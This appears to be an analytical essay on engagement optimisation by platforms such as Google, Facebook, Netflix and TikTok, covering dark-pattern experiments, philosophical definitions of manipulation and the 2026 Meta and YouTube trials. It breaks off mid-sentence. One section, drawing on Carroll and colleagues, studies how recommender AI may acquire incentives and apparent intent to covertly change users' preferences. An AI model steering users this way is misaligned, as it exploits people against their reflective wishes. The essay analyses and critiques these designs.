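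Even so, the specialists thought that a short-term gain rarely turns into a long-term loss. When Netflix reviewed 200 of its tests, the results at two weeks and at two months led to the same decision in 95% of cases. This supports the critics more than the companies, because it suggests that a trick that raises engagement within two weeks will usually still raise it later. But most tests probably have nothing to do with exploitation, and the specialists named three kinds of test whose results reverse more often: changes to how a platform judges the quality of content, pricing, and "hyper monetization" in games, which raises revenue at first and then drives players away. Teams also tend to stop a test early when it goes very badly, so there is little evidence on whether such changes would have produced gains later.

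### People who learn to ignore advertisements

One delayed cost that Google has studied in detail is "ads blindness", in which people become less willing to click on the advertisements beside their search results. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how the company measured it.

Adding advertisements changes the number of clicks immediately, and this direct effect varies with the season and with other changes to the site. To separate it from what users learn, Google compared groups that saw the same kind of page on the same day but had different histories. One group saw the extra advertisements every day, usually for about three months. Each day, Google also showed them to a fresh random sample of people who normally saw the standard page. If the first group clicked less than the fresh sample, its past experience was the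 likely reason. (Google was tracking browsers, so one person could count more than once.)

People's willingness to click on advertisements depended on the quality of those they had already seen. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, it moved gradually towards a new level. Whether extra advertisements pay therefore depends on how often people click once they have adjusted. If a company that charges by the click shows 10% more advertisements and people end up clicking on each one 10% less often, its revenue falls by 1% (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99).

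Google responded by cutting the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the paper that their article summarises, suggests that other websites could also show fewer advertisements, with "long-term neutral, or even positive, business impact". Hohnhold and colleagues worked for Google, and their article gives no revenue figures, but the company probably wouldn't have risked so much advertising revenue if it had doubted the result.

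The losses can take a long time to appear. Sigerson and colleagues cite a test at Pandora, a music streaming service, in which the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

Google's result may not apply to social media. Someone who clicks on a bad search advertisement is disappointed within seconds and can avoid the next one, so Google loses a click. In a social feed, a person can ignore every advertisement and still scroll for an hour. Facebook's long test without advertisements showed that advertisements barely reduced what its service was worth to the median user.

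### Sending fewer notifications

Notifications act on impulses more directly, since they prompt people to open an app they weren't thinking about. In a test described by Sigerson and colleagues, Facebook sent some users only the notifications it judged relevant. Those users spent less time on Facebook at first, so a two-week test would have made the change look like a mistake, but after a year they were spending more time there than users who still received the usual number.

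Other tests had similar results. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later system that again reduced the daily number, while people clicked on a larger share of them. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) describes a live test of software trained by reinforcement learning to account for each notification's long-term effects. The best version sent fewer notifications than the existing system, and more people used the service each day. This software learned to interrupt people less, whereas Russell fears that software which looks further ahead will learn to change them.

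These results show that companies can profit from annoying people less, but that is different from helping people do what they would choose on reflection. Facebook's restraint led people to spend more time on the site, which does not help someone who wanted to spend less. Instagram's 2022 system chose the notifications most likely to change what a user did, instead of those most likely to get a click. The company sends fewer notifications this way but may influence people just as much. Someone who opens Instagram every morning anyway would get fewer reminders, while someone who had been staying away might still get one.

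Doctorow is right that prompts wear off as people get used to them, but some keep part of their effect. Pinterest tested badges, the small markers on an app's icon that signal something new, for more than a year. Sigerson and colleagues report that the badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run.

### Clickbait and the users who come back

Many platforms also give up some engagement by ranking on quality. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) defines a quality score as a rating of an item that doesn't depend on who is viewing it, such as how likely it is to be spam or clickbait. The 18 specialists at a workshop, including people from seven large platforms, generally believed that many such scores make users more likely to keep coming back.

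The best example comes from Facebook, which removed some of the quality scores from the ranking formula for a random group of users. The most important of these penalised clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, according to an internal company document. After two years, it was less active than other users.

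YouTube made the opposite change, and its results also reversed over time. It lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, and after three weeks watch time was down by 0.5%. After three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in the group without the change. Sigerson and colleagues describe another test, in which Microsoft's search engine, Bing, deliberately gave some people less relevant results. Those people worked harder on each search, which could look like engagement, but gradually came back less often.

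A company that wants to keep its users therefore has a financial reason to limit clickbait. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a platform steers people away from bad products whose appeal fades quickly. Clickbait fits that description, because a misleading headline disappoints as soon as the reader opens the article. However, the evidence is a handful of cases, and companies may be more willing to discuss the ones in which higher quality was good for business. Cunningham and colleagues also give no figure for the later fall at Facebook.

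Platforms use quality scores to correct engagement ranking, which seems to keep people coming back. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have kept groups of users on roughly chronological feeds for long periods. These users spend substantially less time on the platform and return less often, and the difference lasts for months or years. A paper published in 2022 reported that people in one such group, set up by Twitter in 2016, were seeing about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. If engagement ranking drove people away faster than it drew them in, the chronological groups should eventually have caught up. But the ordinary feeds also used quality scores, so these tests don't show how a feed ranked purely by engagement would do.

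### Toxic posts that bring in money

Removing unpleasant content can also cost a platform money. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. The extension hid rude or hostile text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random group for six weeks, without telling them when it began. It hid any text that software predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic, which was 7% of posts, comments and replies.

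People in this group spent 1.3 minutes less a day on Facebook in their browsers, a fall of 9.2%. They saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. At average advertising prices, the researchers estimate that the two companies would have lost about $440 in total, or roughly 60 cents per participant.

Hiding 7% of the text might reduce use by leaving less to read. The researchers partly address this with a second experiment, a survey that showed posts to 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, even though this took time and earned them nothing, so toxic posts seem to make people curious.

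Whether people would rather avoid toxic posts depends on the kind of post. The survey found some evidence that people wanted more money to read further posts like a hateful one than to read posts like a similar neutral one. Swearing made no clear difference to the amount they wanted, and people found the post with swearing more entertaining than a milder version. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues describe someone who dislikes hostile posts but can't resist reading the replies. Such a person is worth more to an advertising platform when their feed is unpleasant, which is close to the steering claim. The survey suggests that hateful posts may have this effect on some people, but it doesn't support the same conclusion about toxic posts in general.

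Six weeks is also too short to rule out a reversal like the one at Facebook. People might have grown fonder of a less hostile site over a year or two, especially if everyone's feed had changed at once. Participants' own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, so changing the feed for a whole platform would probably reduce hostility further. The loss of revenue is well supported for the first six weeks, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it would last.

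Twitter's recent history gives little support to Clegg's argument that advertisers will punish a hostile platform. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, many advertisers said they worried about where their ads would appear. According to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, the average price of a thousand ad views fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, but rose to $2.23 in 2024.

### What Netflix gains from more viewing

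Netflix earns most of its money from subscriptions. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) report a test on 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. Netflix froze its recommender system for one group at the start and gave the other group each improvement it made during the test.

The group with the improvements watched for 0.37% more hours, which is about 27 seconds a day for someone who watches two hours. They also watched something on 0.21% more days, gave 0.57% more positive ratings and watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, if the title was shorter). The average title they played was about as good a match as before. A slightly smaller share of plays reached the half-hour mark or received a positive rating, probably because people were trying more titles they would otherwise have skipped.

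The main results cover viewing and ratings. The positive ratings suggest that people found more to enjoy, but the results don't show whether fewer people cancelled, whether Netflix earned more, or whether viewers were later glad they had spent the extra time watching. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether exploiting or respecting users pays. Netflix does train its recommender system on plays and ratings as proxies for keeping subscribers, which shows that a company can charge a subscription and still try to increase engagement.

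### What decides whether exploitation pays

Clickbait and hostile comments both raise engagement at first, but users can more easily tell what is wrong with clickbait. People who open an empty article know which site sent them there. Someone who sleeps badly after an hour of scrolling may blame work or their own lack of discipline, in which case the platform loses nothing. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking rarely affect people's satisfaction with a platform enough for a typical test to detect. Most of the changes may be too small to matter, but people may also fail to connect a worse experience with its cause.

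Users must also have somewhere better to go. A person who gets poor results from Bing can try another search engine in seconds, whereas someone who leaves Instagram loses touch with friends who stay. When leaving is hard, the platform's losses are more likely to level off before they exceed the gain.

When users can easily switch platforms, a company that shows restraint can also lose more of their attention. When the browser extension hid toxic posts, participants spent 1.8 minutes more a day on sites where it didn't work, mostly other social media such as Reddit. They may just have been filling spare time, but if people go elsewhere for the hostility that one site removes, a company that cleans up its feed loses attention to rivals that don't. Competition is similar in Ichihashi and Kim's model, where each platform gains by being slightly more addictive than the other.

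How a company earns money affects how much it loses when a user leaves. An advertising platform gains something from each extra minute a user spends on it, but loses all future income from a user who quits. A game maker can take a large sum from a few players in a week, and may not mind losing them if it has another game to sell them next year. A subscription service may profit from a habit that makes people reluctant to cancel.

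Exploitation may benefit the people who approve it even when it would eventually hurt the company. Cunningham and colleagues report that teams typically decide whether to launch a feature after one or two weeks, and that their broader goals cover six to twelve months. In the worked example where visits keep falling, first-year revenue is about 4% higher than it would have been otherwise, so a manager judged on that year's total looks successful even though monthly revenue has already fallen below its old level. Moehring and colleagues add that investors in advertising businesses usually want growth every quarter.

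Longer-term targets help only if teams can't meet them artificially. Past data might show, for example, that people who use an app on the seventh day after a change are likely to be using it on the sixtieth. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a team could then raise its seventh-day figure by notifying everyone that day, without making anyone more likely to stay.

### Tests that outsiders cannot see

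The companies hold the best evidence on all this. According to Moehring and colleagues, many platforms keep "holdout" groups, whose users don't receive new features, sometimes for years. Companies have not disclosed most of these tests. Researchers used one to study Facebook's advertisements after they "stumbled upon this ideal experiment running in the wild", as Collis writes in slides on *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*.

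The published record probably makes restraint look more profitable than it is. Google and Meta chose to publish tests in which showing fewer advertisements or sending fewer notifications had good results. A company that found a harmful feature was still making money after two years would have little reason to publish the finding. Researchers outside the platforms ran the toxicity experiment, which found that restraint costs money, but they could change only what people saw in a desktop browser.

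Outsiders can't make up for this by studying ordinary usage records, even if a company shares them. People who use an app heavily this month tend to use it heavily next year for reasons unrelated to its design, such as having more free time. Sigerson and colleagues report that when researchers at Pandora compared a range of statistical methods with the results of a 21-month experiment, the methods were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

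Moehring and colleagues want platforms to publish the results of the year-long tests they propose. They also want independent auditors to check the results, because a company could make its latest product look better by neglecting the software that serves the holdout group. At a minimum, they want platforms to report how many users stay, what users say about their experience, and measures of harm or benefit such as well-being. This list doesn't include revenue, so the public could learn that a year of changes had made users worse off but not how much money the company made from those changes.

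## How engagement optimisation differs from deliberate manipulation

Suppose a company learns from a year-long test that its feed makes people lose sleep, and keeps the feed because it makes money. Many people would call this manipulation. If the company had never run the test, its users would see the same posts and lose the same amount of sleep, but "manipulation" would seem less fitting, and philosophers disagree about whether it would still apply.

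A platform could systematically direct users' impulses toward revenue without anyone intending to manipulate them. Whether anyone does intend it still affects who deserves blame and what might help, since trying to expose a plan to exploit people won't work if no plan exists.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly exploits weaknesses in how another person makes decisions. The influence is hidden if that person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their choice. Persuasion offers reasons and coercion removes every acceptable alternative, but both usually happen in the open.

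On this account, a nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it helps people reflect. Putting healthy food at eye level in a canteen is plausibly manipulative, since it works outside people's awareness and relies on a bias. Susser and colleagues add that the benefits may still justify it.

A ranked feed only partly fits this definition. Users know that software chooses the posts, but they can't see that a particular video came next because people like them tend to stay up for it. It is less clear whether the software targets weaknesses. A model that predicts watch time will use a viewer's tiredness if that lengthens viewing, but it uses a love of cooking in the same way, and its prediction doesn't distinguish between them. The company may only intend for people to watch more.

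A company that looked for unhappy teenagers and timed its advertisements to reach them would fit the description of deliberate manipulation much better than one that only optimised for engagement. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents that described an ability to detect when young users felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this ability to target advertisements, though Susser and colleagues point out that it didn't deny being able to.

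*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper about chatbots, defines manipulation by AI as covertly steering someone toward a hidden objective. An ordinary feed fits this definition poorly, because few people would be surprised to learn that a free video app is designed to keep them watching.

### Careless influence

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be hidden. In one of his examples, a father keeps telling his adult daughter how sick with fear her parents will be if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, a woman who works in online marketing starts seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them, but they still make her doubt her decision not to have children.

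Klenk also thinks that the hidden-influence view puts the burden on the wrong people. If manipulation must be hidden, a victim ends it by seeing through it, which suggests that victims ought to be more alert. Governments might then educate the public instead of restraining companies. Susser and colleagues can partly reply that the attempt to hide is central, so an attempt the victim discovers is still attempted manipulation, even though it failed. This reply doesn't help with the marketing expert, because the advertisements work on her despite what she knows.

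Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons to do so. The manipulator need not plan to deceive. On this view, even a true and useful notification is manipulative if the company would still have sent it had it given the user no reason to open the app.

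By this standard, almost any feed that a company tunes purely for engagement is manipulative. An A/B test that measures only use will favour the version that people use more, whether it informs or nags them. Klenk's idea of carelessness is close to what Zuboff calls "radical indifference", but it doesn't depend on her claims about how much power the companies have.

The obvious objection is that this definition counts far too much as manipulation, including most selling. Klenk accepts that the definition is this broad but replies that "manipulation" needn't be a criticism. Parents often get small children to do things without explaining why, and he suspects that this is often permissible. This answers the objection but makes the definition less useful to critics of platforms, who would have to show separately that a manipulative feed wrongs its users.

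Klenk (2021) also doubts whether machines can influence people in any other way, arguing that most AI systems can't grasp causes, let alone reasons. Language models have made that much less convincing as a general claim, but it still applies to a ranker that predicts only clicks and watch time, because the ranker takes no account of why someone might want to watch.

### Why some accounts require intent

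A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent can include harmless things. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses one such definition, written for language models. The researchers who proposed it conceded that it might cover a story that plays on the reader's emotions. If any effective influence that bypassed reasoning were manipulation, sad films and graphic road-safety posters would count too.

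Leaving intent out of the definition of manipulation also makes it hard to exclude accidents. Software that learns by trial and error sometimes takes random actions to learn their effects. One of these might be covert, harmful and good for the software's score, but Carroll and colleagues think it would be too lax to call this manipulation if the software doesn't repeat it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) likewise uses intent to separate chance events from a systematic pattern.

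The philosopher Marcia Baron takes a position between Klenk's and the stricter accounts. As Carroll and colleagues describe her view, a manipulator needn't be aware of any intent to manipulate, and need only intend a result and be reckless about how to get it. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so on Baron's view, what a company had learned about its feed would matter a great deal.

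### Acting against desires one endorses

A feed could also harm people without manipulating them. Brown starts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between the desires people have and their second-order desires, which concern what they want to want. A smoker, for example, may crave a cigarette but wish they didn't. Brown argues that feeds set people's actions against their second-order desires "by design", because the feeds learn from signals that reveal little about those desires.

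"By design" here means that the problem follows from how the software works, not that anyone intended it. Brown therefore agrees that a faulty measure causes the harm, but sees the harm differently: people who keep acting on desires they disown are failing to be themselves, even if they lose no money or sleep. Brown probably goes too far in saying that behaviour can't reveal what people want on reflection. Twitter users rated posts chosen by engagement ranking slightly higher than chronological ones, which would be surprising if clicks carried no information about what users want.

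Brown also thinks that feeds can help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House began to question her sexuality after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist, and she realised that she was bisexual. But people can misread a feed. Brown imagines a progressive Muslim woman in London whose feed fills up with conservative religious posts. The woman concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and sees less of her relatives, but the software recommended the posts mainly because of where she lives. Brown wants recommender systems to explain their recommendations because an unexplained feed can mislead people even if nobody is exploiting them.

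### Four tests

Carroll and colleagues separate four questions about manipulation instead of settling on one definition: whether a system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether the influence does harm.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the system's reward in training. Researchers find incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to the things they affect, ending at the reward. If a path from a recommendation to the reward runs through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change that state. Such a path exists if the reward includes tomorrow's watch time, but not if it covers only tonight's video.

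A system may never act on an incentive if it has too little data or training to discover what works. Engineers can also try to hide the incentive by training the system as if its recommendations had no effect on users.

**Intent.** Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They don't mean that it has a mind or bears moral responsibility. One of them, Henry Ashton, has proposed a more exact version, in which a system intends a result if

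- it could have acted differently,
- it can observe whether the result occurs,
- it foresees that its action will cause the result, and
- the result benefits it.

Under Ashton's conditions, a ranker that chooses each video by predicted watch time intends people to watch for longer, because it could have chosen other videos, it observes how long people watch, it predicts this in advance, and longer viewing raises its score. It doesn't intend compulsive use, because it neither observes nor predicts whether the viewer wished they could stop. A ranker with a longer horizon might come closer to intending compulsive use if it learned to predict how tonight's choice affects tomorrow's visits, but it would still have no information about regret.

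These conditions are hard to check, because a learning system's expectations are usually encoded in millions of numbers. Another approach is to look only at behaviour and ask whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. Kasirzadeh and Evans use much the same comparison to define user tampering.

Influence is covert to the extent that people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they are aware is unreliable, since they may misunderstand the software, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, because they regard influence that people know about as persuasion if people accept it and coercion if they don't.

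That makes it hard to classify someone who knows that autoplay will keep them up, wishes it wouldn't, and watches anyway. They can close the app, so nobody is forcing them. Such people seem common, since participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues mostly foresaw their overuse and still wanted limits. Klenk's view handles this case better. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

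Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition of harm under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Applying this definition to a feed requires deciding what the user would have seen instead. The same feed might look harmful compared with a chronological feed but not compared with a rival company's.

Carroll and colleagues criticise Zhu and colleagues for equating manipulation with any significant change in preferences, because people also change for the better. For example, software that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises would be useless if it didn't change what the pupil believed. As a partial solution, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they want to spend on a platform next month, and later asking whether they approve of how their habits have changed. Platforms may not want to act on the answers, since some users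 will ask to spend less time there.

### Four cases

The table applies the tests to four designs. Its entries are judgements, and some of them would change with the details.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed with labelled advertisements | To sell through the advertisements; none in the order of posts | To sell | Low | Depends on what people buy |
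| Feed ranked by predicted watch time | To lengthen viewing | To lengthen viewing, but not to cause compulsive use | Partial, since users can't see why each video appears | Varies between users |
| The same feed, kept after the company learns that it feeds compulsive use | The same | The company knowingly accepts compulsive use | Higher, if the company keeps the finding to itself | Known to the company |
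| Cancellation page built to exhaust the user | To keep collecting fees | To stop people from leaving | Low, since users can see most of the obstacles | Lost time and unwanted fees |

The two watch-time feeds differ only in what the company knows. A defender could say that knowing about a side effect is not the same as intending it. A brewery knows that some of its customers are alcoholics, but few people would say it manipulates them by selling beer. A reasonable test is whether the company would keep the feed if compulsive users brought in no money. If it would switch to a gentler feed, their compulsion is part of its reason for keeping the current one, and calling the compulsion a side effect is misleading.

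The cancellation page is the most deliberate of the four designs but also one of the least hidden, so it may not be manipulation on a strict reading of Susser and colleagues' definition. It better fits another theory they describe, in which manipulation is pressure that makes refusing harder without amounting to force. It is plainly manipulative on Klenk's account, because the obstacles give people no reason to stay.

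### What dark patterns can do

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Strahilevitz, 2022) describes two experiments that tested how well obstacles of this kind work when people are trying to refuse a service rather than cancel one. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz ran both on large samples weighted to match the American population.

In the first, participants answered questions about privacy for ten minutes. The researchers then told them that they were highly concerned about their privacy, and that a partner company had signed them up for a data protection plan. The plan was free at first and would later charge a monthly fee. Participants believed that their own money was at stake, but the researchers never took any payments, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns: Can Consumers Break Out?*

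A control group could accept or decline. People who saw the mild dark pattern could choose "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options". To refuse, they had to choose the second and then select a statement saying they did not want to protect their data or credit history. The aggressive version also showed up to three screens of information, each with a ten-second countdown. Anyone who still refused saw a final prompt, where clicking "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan.

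| Version | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals | Quit the survey | Expressed anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% | – | 5.7% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% | 1.5% | 6.1% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% | 11.1% | 12.8% |

The mild dark patterns more than doubled acceptance and annoyed almost nobody. The aggressive ones persuaded more people but drove away one in nine, and they worsened moods only among people who refused the plan. Strahilevitz considers mild dark patterns the most insidious for this reason. A company worried about its reputation could use them with little fear of a backlash, at least in the few minutes the experiment covered. The experiment couldn't show how people would react after paying for several months.

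The second experiment gave 3,777 people different combinations of tricks and varied the price. At $8.99 a month, 19.8% accepted the plan, compared with 17.3% at $38.99, a difference that could be due to chance. Such a small difference is odd if people were weighing up the plan, but the first month was free, and nearly three-quarters said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after it. Strahilevitz thinks far fewer would actually have cancelled.

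Half of the participants also faced a double-negative question asking whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third said yes and so accepted it, but when asked afterwards, only half of those people said that they had accepted. The others had agreed without realising it, which is hidden influence. Dark patterns raised acceptance from 7.2% to 17.8% among people with no education beyond high school, but only from 17.8% to 22% among graduates.

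None of this required personal data. Participants heard about a "privacy propensity score", but it was part of the cover story, and everyone in a group saw the same screens. Some of the clearest evidence of manipulation therefore comes from fixed designs that use no information about the user, which critics who attribute platforms' power to surveillance have to account for. This evidence doesn't help sceptics much either, because it means that weak or inaccurate targeting doesn't protect people.

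Evidence from real websites offers some support. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) gave people a browser extension that randomly varied the design of the cookie requests they saw. In preliminary results, hiding some of the options behind an extra click raised consent the most, while purely visual tricks had smaller effects. But people accepted all cookies more than half the time even without tricks, and a cookie, unlike a subscription, costs no money.

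### A design that nobody drew up

A company can arrive at a manipulative design without anyone proposing it, whereas somebody has to write a double-negative question. *Dark Patterns: Past, Present, and Future* (2020), co-written by Narayanan, gives an example. A company tests a smaller "Sponsored" label on the advertisements in its search results, and clicks go up. The test doesn't show that clicks rose because fewer people noticed they were clicking on an advertisement. Google once changed its labels so that advertisements were harder to tell from other results, and reversed the change after a backlash.

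A longer series of tests can go further. Suppose that everyone who starts to cancel a subscription finishes, and that the company tries out small changes to the page. One asks people why they are leaving. Others offer a discount, list the films they have saved, or ask them to confirm in case they clicked by mistake. Each has a respectable purpose, and each causes 7% of the people who would otherwise have finished to stay. After ten such changes, the share who finish is

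0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48

More than half of the people who set out to cancel now end up not cancelling. Nobody proposed a page that would stop half of them from cancelling, and no single test had a large effect.

The rule for keeping changes determines the direction. If the company had also tried ten changes that made leaving easier, it would have dropped them all, because it was counting how many subscribers stayed. That count includes both people who were glad of the discount and people who gave up at the sixth screen. *Dark Patterns* advises companies to check each test against at least one long-term measure, such as how many users they retain. Measuring retention could reveal the damage done by a misleading label, but it would make the cancellation page look even better, since people who fail to leave count as retained.

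Whether this process has intent depends on the test for intent. No person planned the page and no software reasoned about it. But the company would have removed the obstacles if they hadn't kept people from leaving, so the process as a whole passes the behavioural test. Carroll and colleagues think repeated retraining and tuning could select rankers in the same way, as Krueger and colleagues found in simulations.

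The behavioural test may be too broad to identify deliberate manipulation. Some orchids resemble female wasps because the resemblance lures males, but nobody thinks that an orchid intends to deceive. Passing the test shows that the page exists because of its effect on people, not by coincidence, but it doesn't show that anyone is guilty of anything.

### Who is responsible

One view is that optimisation becomes manipulation only when somebody at the company knows what the page does. If each designer made a defensible change, blaming them for the combined effect would treat an accident as fraud. Every interface influences people somehow. The law professor Justin Hurwitz told Congress that "dark pattern" is "a new term for an old practice", using design to prompt the behaviour the designer wants (*Written Testimony of Justin (Gus) Hurwitz*, 2020). On this view, the company becomes responsible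 when it receives evidence of harm. The drawback is that a company can avoid responsibility by never looking for that evidence.

The other answer is that the company is responsible from the start, because it chose the measure, ran the tests, kept the winning designs and collected the fees. Carroll and colleagues insist that ascribing intent to software doesn't excuse the people who build it, even when it behaves unpredictably. *Dark Patterns* places the duty on organisations, since individual designers can rarely change how a company makes decisions. *Dark Patterns as Disloyal Design*, a law article, says the wrong is self-dealing, where a company uses its control of a design to benefit itself at the expense of someone vulnerable. Self-dealing can be shown without finding an employee who meant to deceive.

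This second answer is more convincing when the harm is foreseeable, as it is here. The law professor Lauren Willis argues in *Deception by Design* that digital design will produce deception if the law doesn't restrain it. Carroll and colleagues report that she also warns that companies may create so many versions of a page that they can't monitor them all or reconstruct what a given person saw. That makes it harder to prove a case against a company, but it is a poor excuse, because the company chose to run more versions than it could check.

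Foreseeable harm supports a charge of negligence more readily than one of manipulation. On accounts that require intent, or at least recklessness, calling the company a manipulator takes evidence that it knew how its page affected users or ignored clear signs. Companies could get that evidence cheaply. Luguri and Strahilevitz measured how many people had misunderstood their double negative by asking them afterwards what they had agreed to. A subscription service could likewise survey a random sample of people who started to cancel but didn't finish, and ask whether they had meant to stay.

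## What company records, courts and lawmakers have found

Only a company's own records can show what its managers knew when they approved a design. Outsiders see these records mainly through lawsuits, because a court can order a company to hand over emails, research and test results. The lawyers who receive them pick out the most damaging ones, so the public sees a biased sample.

Legal proceedings also differ in how much they prove. A complaint contains one side's allegations, even when it quotes genuine documents. A preliminary finding by the European Commission follows an investigation, but it is still an accusation that the company can answer. A jury hears evidence from both sides before reaching a verdict, but decides only the questions the judge asks. A company may settle simply to avoid the risk of a trial.

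### Targets for time

In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that Meta did not give its teams the goal of maximising time spent on its apps. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, lawyers showed him emails from 2014 and 2015 in which he had called for double-digit percentage increases in time spent. They also produced a 2022 list of "milestones" for Instagram, which projected that average use would rise from 40 minutes a day in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg answered that Meta had since dropped its time goals, and that senior managers used the milestones to check how the company was doing, not as targets.

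Even by that account, managers tracked whether use rose, which gave their teams a reason to raise it. But the documents don't show whether users were glad of the six extra minutes. A company that expected to improve its app might have forecast the same increase.

In 2012, YouTube set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in 2016. One of its engineering executives told the Los Angeles jury that the company had wanted to give viewers value, not to addict them. That could be true despite the target, because a team can pursue a billion hours in good faith if it makes the mistake, described by Kleinberg and colleagues, of treating watch time as a sign of value.

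Some of TikTok's records became public by accident when reporters found that they could read passages Kentucky had meant to black out in its October 2024 complaint against the company. According to the complaint, TikTok had worked out that people form a habit after watching about 260 videos. Some videos last only eight seconds, so the state calculated that this could take under 35 minutes. The state called such users likely to be addicted, but Anderson and Wood's research on Instagram users shows that a habit isn't an addiction.

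The complaint's evidence about TikTok's time-limit tool for teenagers is more damaging. In the company's own test, the tool reduced average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or about 1.4%. The limits that adults chose for themselves in Allcott and colleagues' experiment cut use by 16%. A TikTok project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Kentucky alleges that TikTok judged the tool partly by whether press coverage of it improved public trust. If so, TikTok learned that the tool barely reduced use and kept it for other reasons. TikTok replied that Kentucky had cherry-picked misleading quotations and taken outdated documents out of context.

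### Young users and known harms

A Meta document shown in Los Angeles said that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". According to another memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep using Instagram as rival apps, although Instagram requires users to be at least 13. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes both documents.

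Many companies try to win customers young, but these records are more serious because Meta was studying the loyalty of children its own rules excluded. They are good evidence that the company valued early habits, though not that it designed features to override children's judgement. Zuckerberg told the jury that safety had always been a priority and asked, of people who have a bad experience, "why would they keep using the product?" One possible answer comes from the students surveyed by Bursztyn and colleagues, many of whom used Instagram while wishing it didn't exist.

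Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in a later case that the company consistently put profit ahead of safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended Meta's record on child safety in testimony at the same trial. Béjar had inside knowledge of the company's work, but he has also campaigned against Meta for years. Because the case settled, a jury never had to choose between the two accounts.

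What Meta knew about harm is harder to establish. In a court filing that became public in November 2025, lawyers suing the company described a 2020 study in which people stopped using Facebook for a week and then reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project. The lawyers say it buried evidence that its product caused harm, while Meta says the method was flawed. The method did have an obvious weakness, because participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have reported feeling better because they expected to. But Meta could have run a better study, and its decision to stop fits the charge of recklessness better than that of deliberate harm.

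### The New Mexico verdict

On 24 March 2026 a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. State investigators had posed as children online, recorded the sexual solicitations they received and noted how Meta responded, according to the Associated Press's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). A judge was to decide a separate claim that Meta had created a public nuisance.

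This was the larger of that week's two awards, but it has less to do with impulses, since a company can mislead parents about predators without steering anyone's behaviour. The verdict is relevant to the steering claim mainly because it casts doubt on Meta's public statements about safety, which are part of the evidence for the company's good intentions.

### What the Los Angeles jury decided

The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman, whom the court called K.G.M. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram before she was 13. She testified that she was on social media "all day long" as a child, and that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had. Her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, among other features. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled with her before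 the trial.

Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, write that the jury decided the companies had "designed their platforms to hook young users". The judge did not ask the jurors that. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta contains seven questions, which come down to these:

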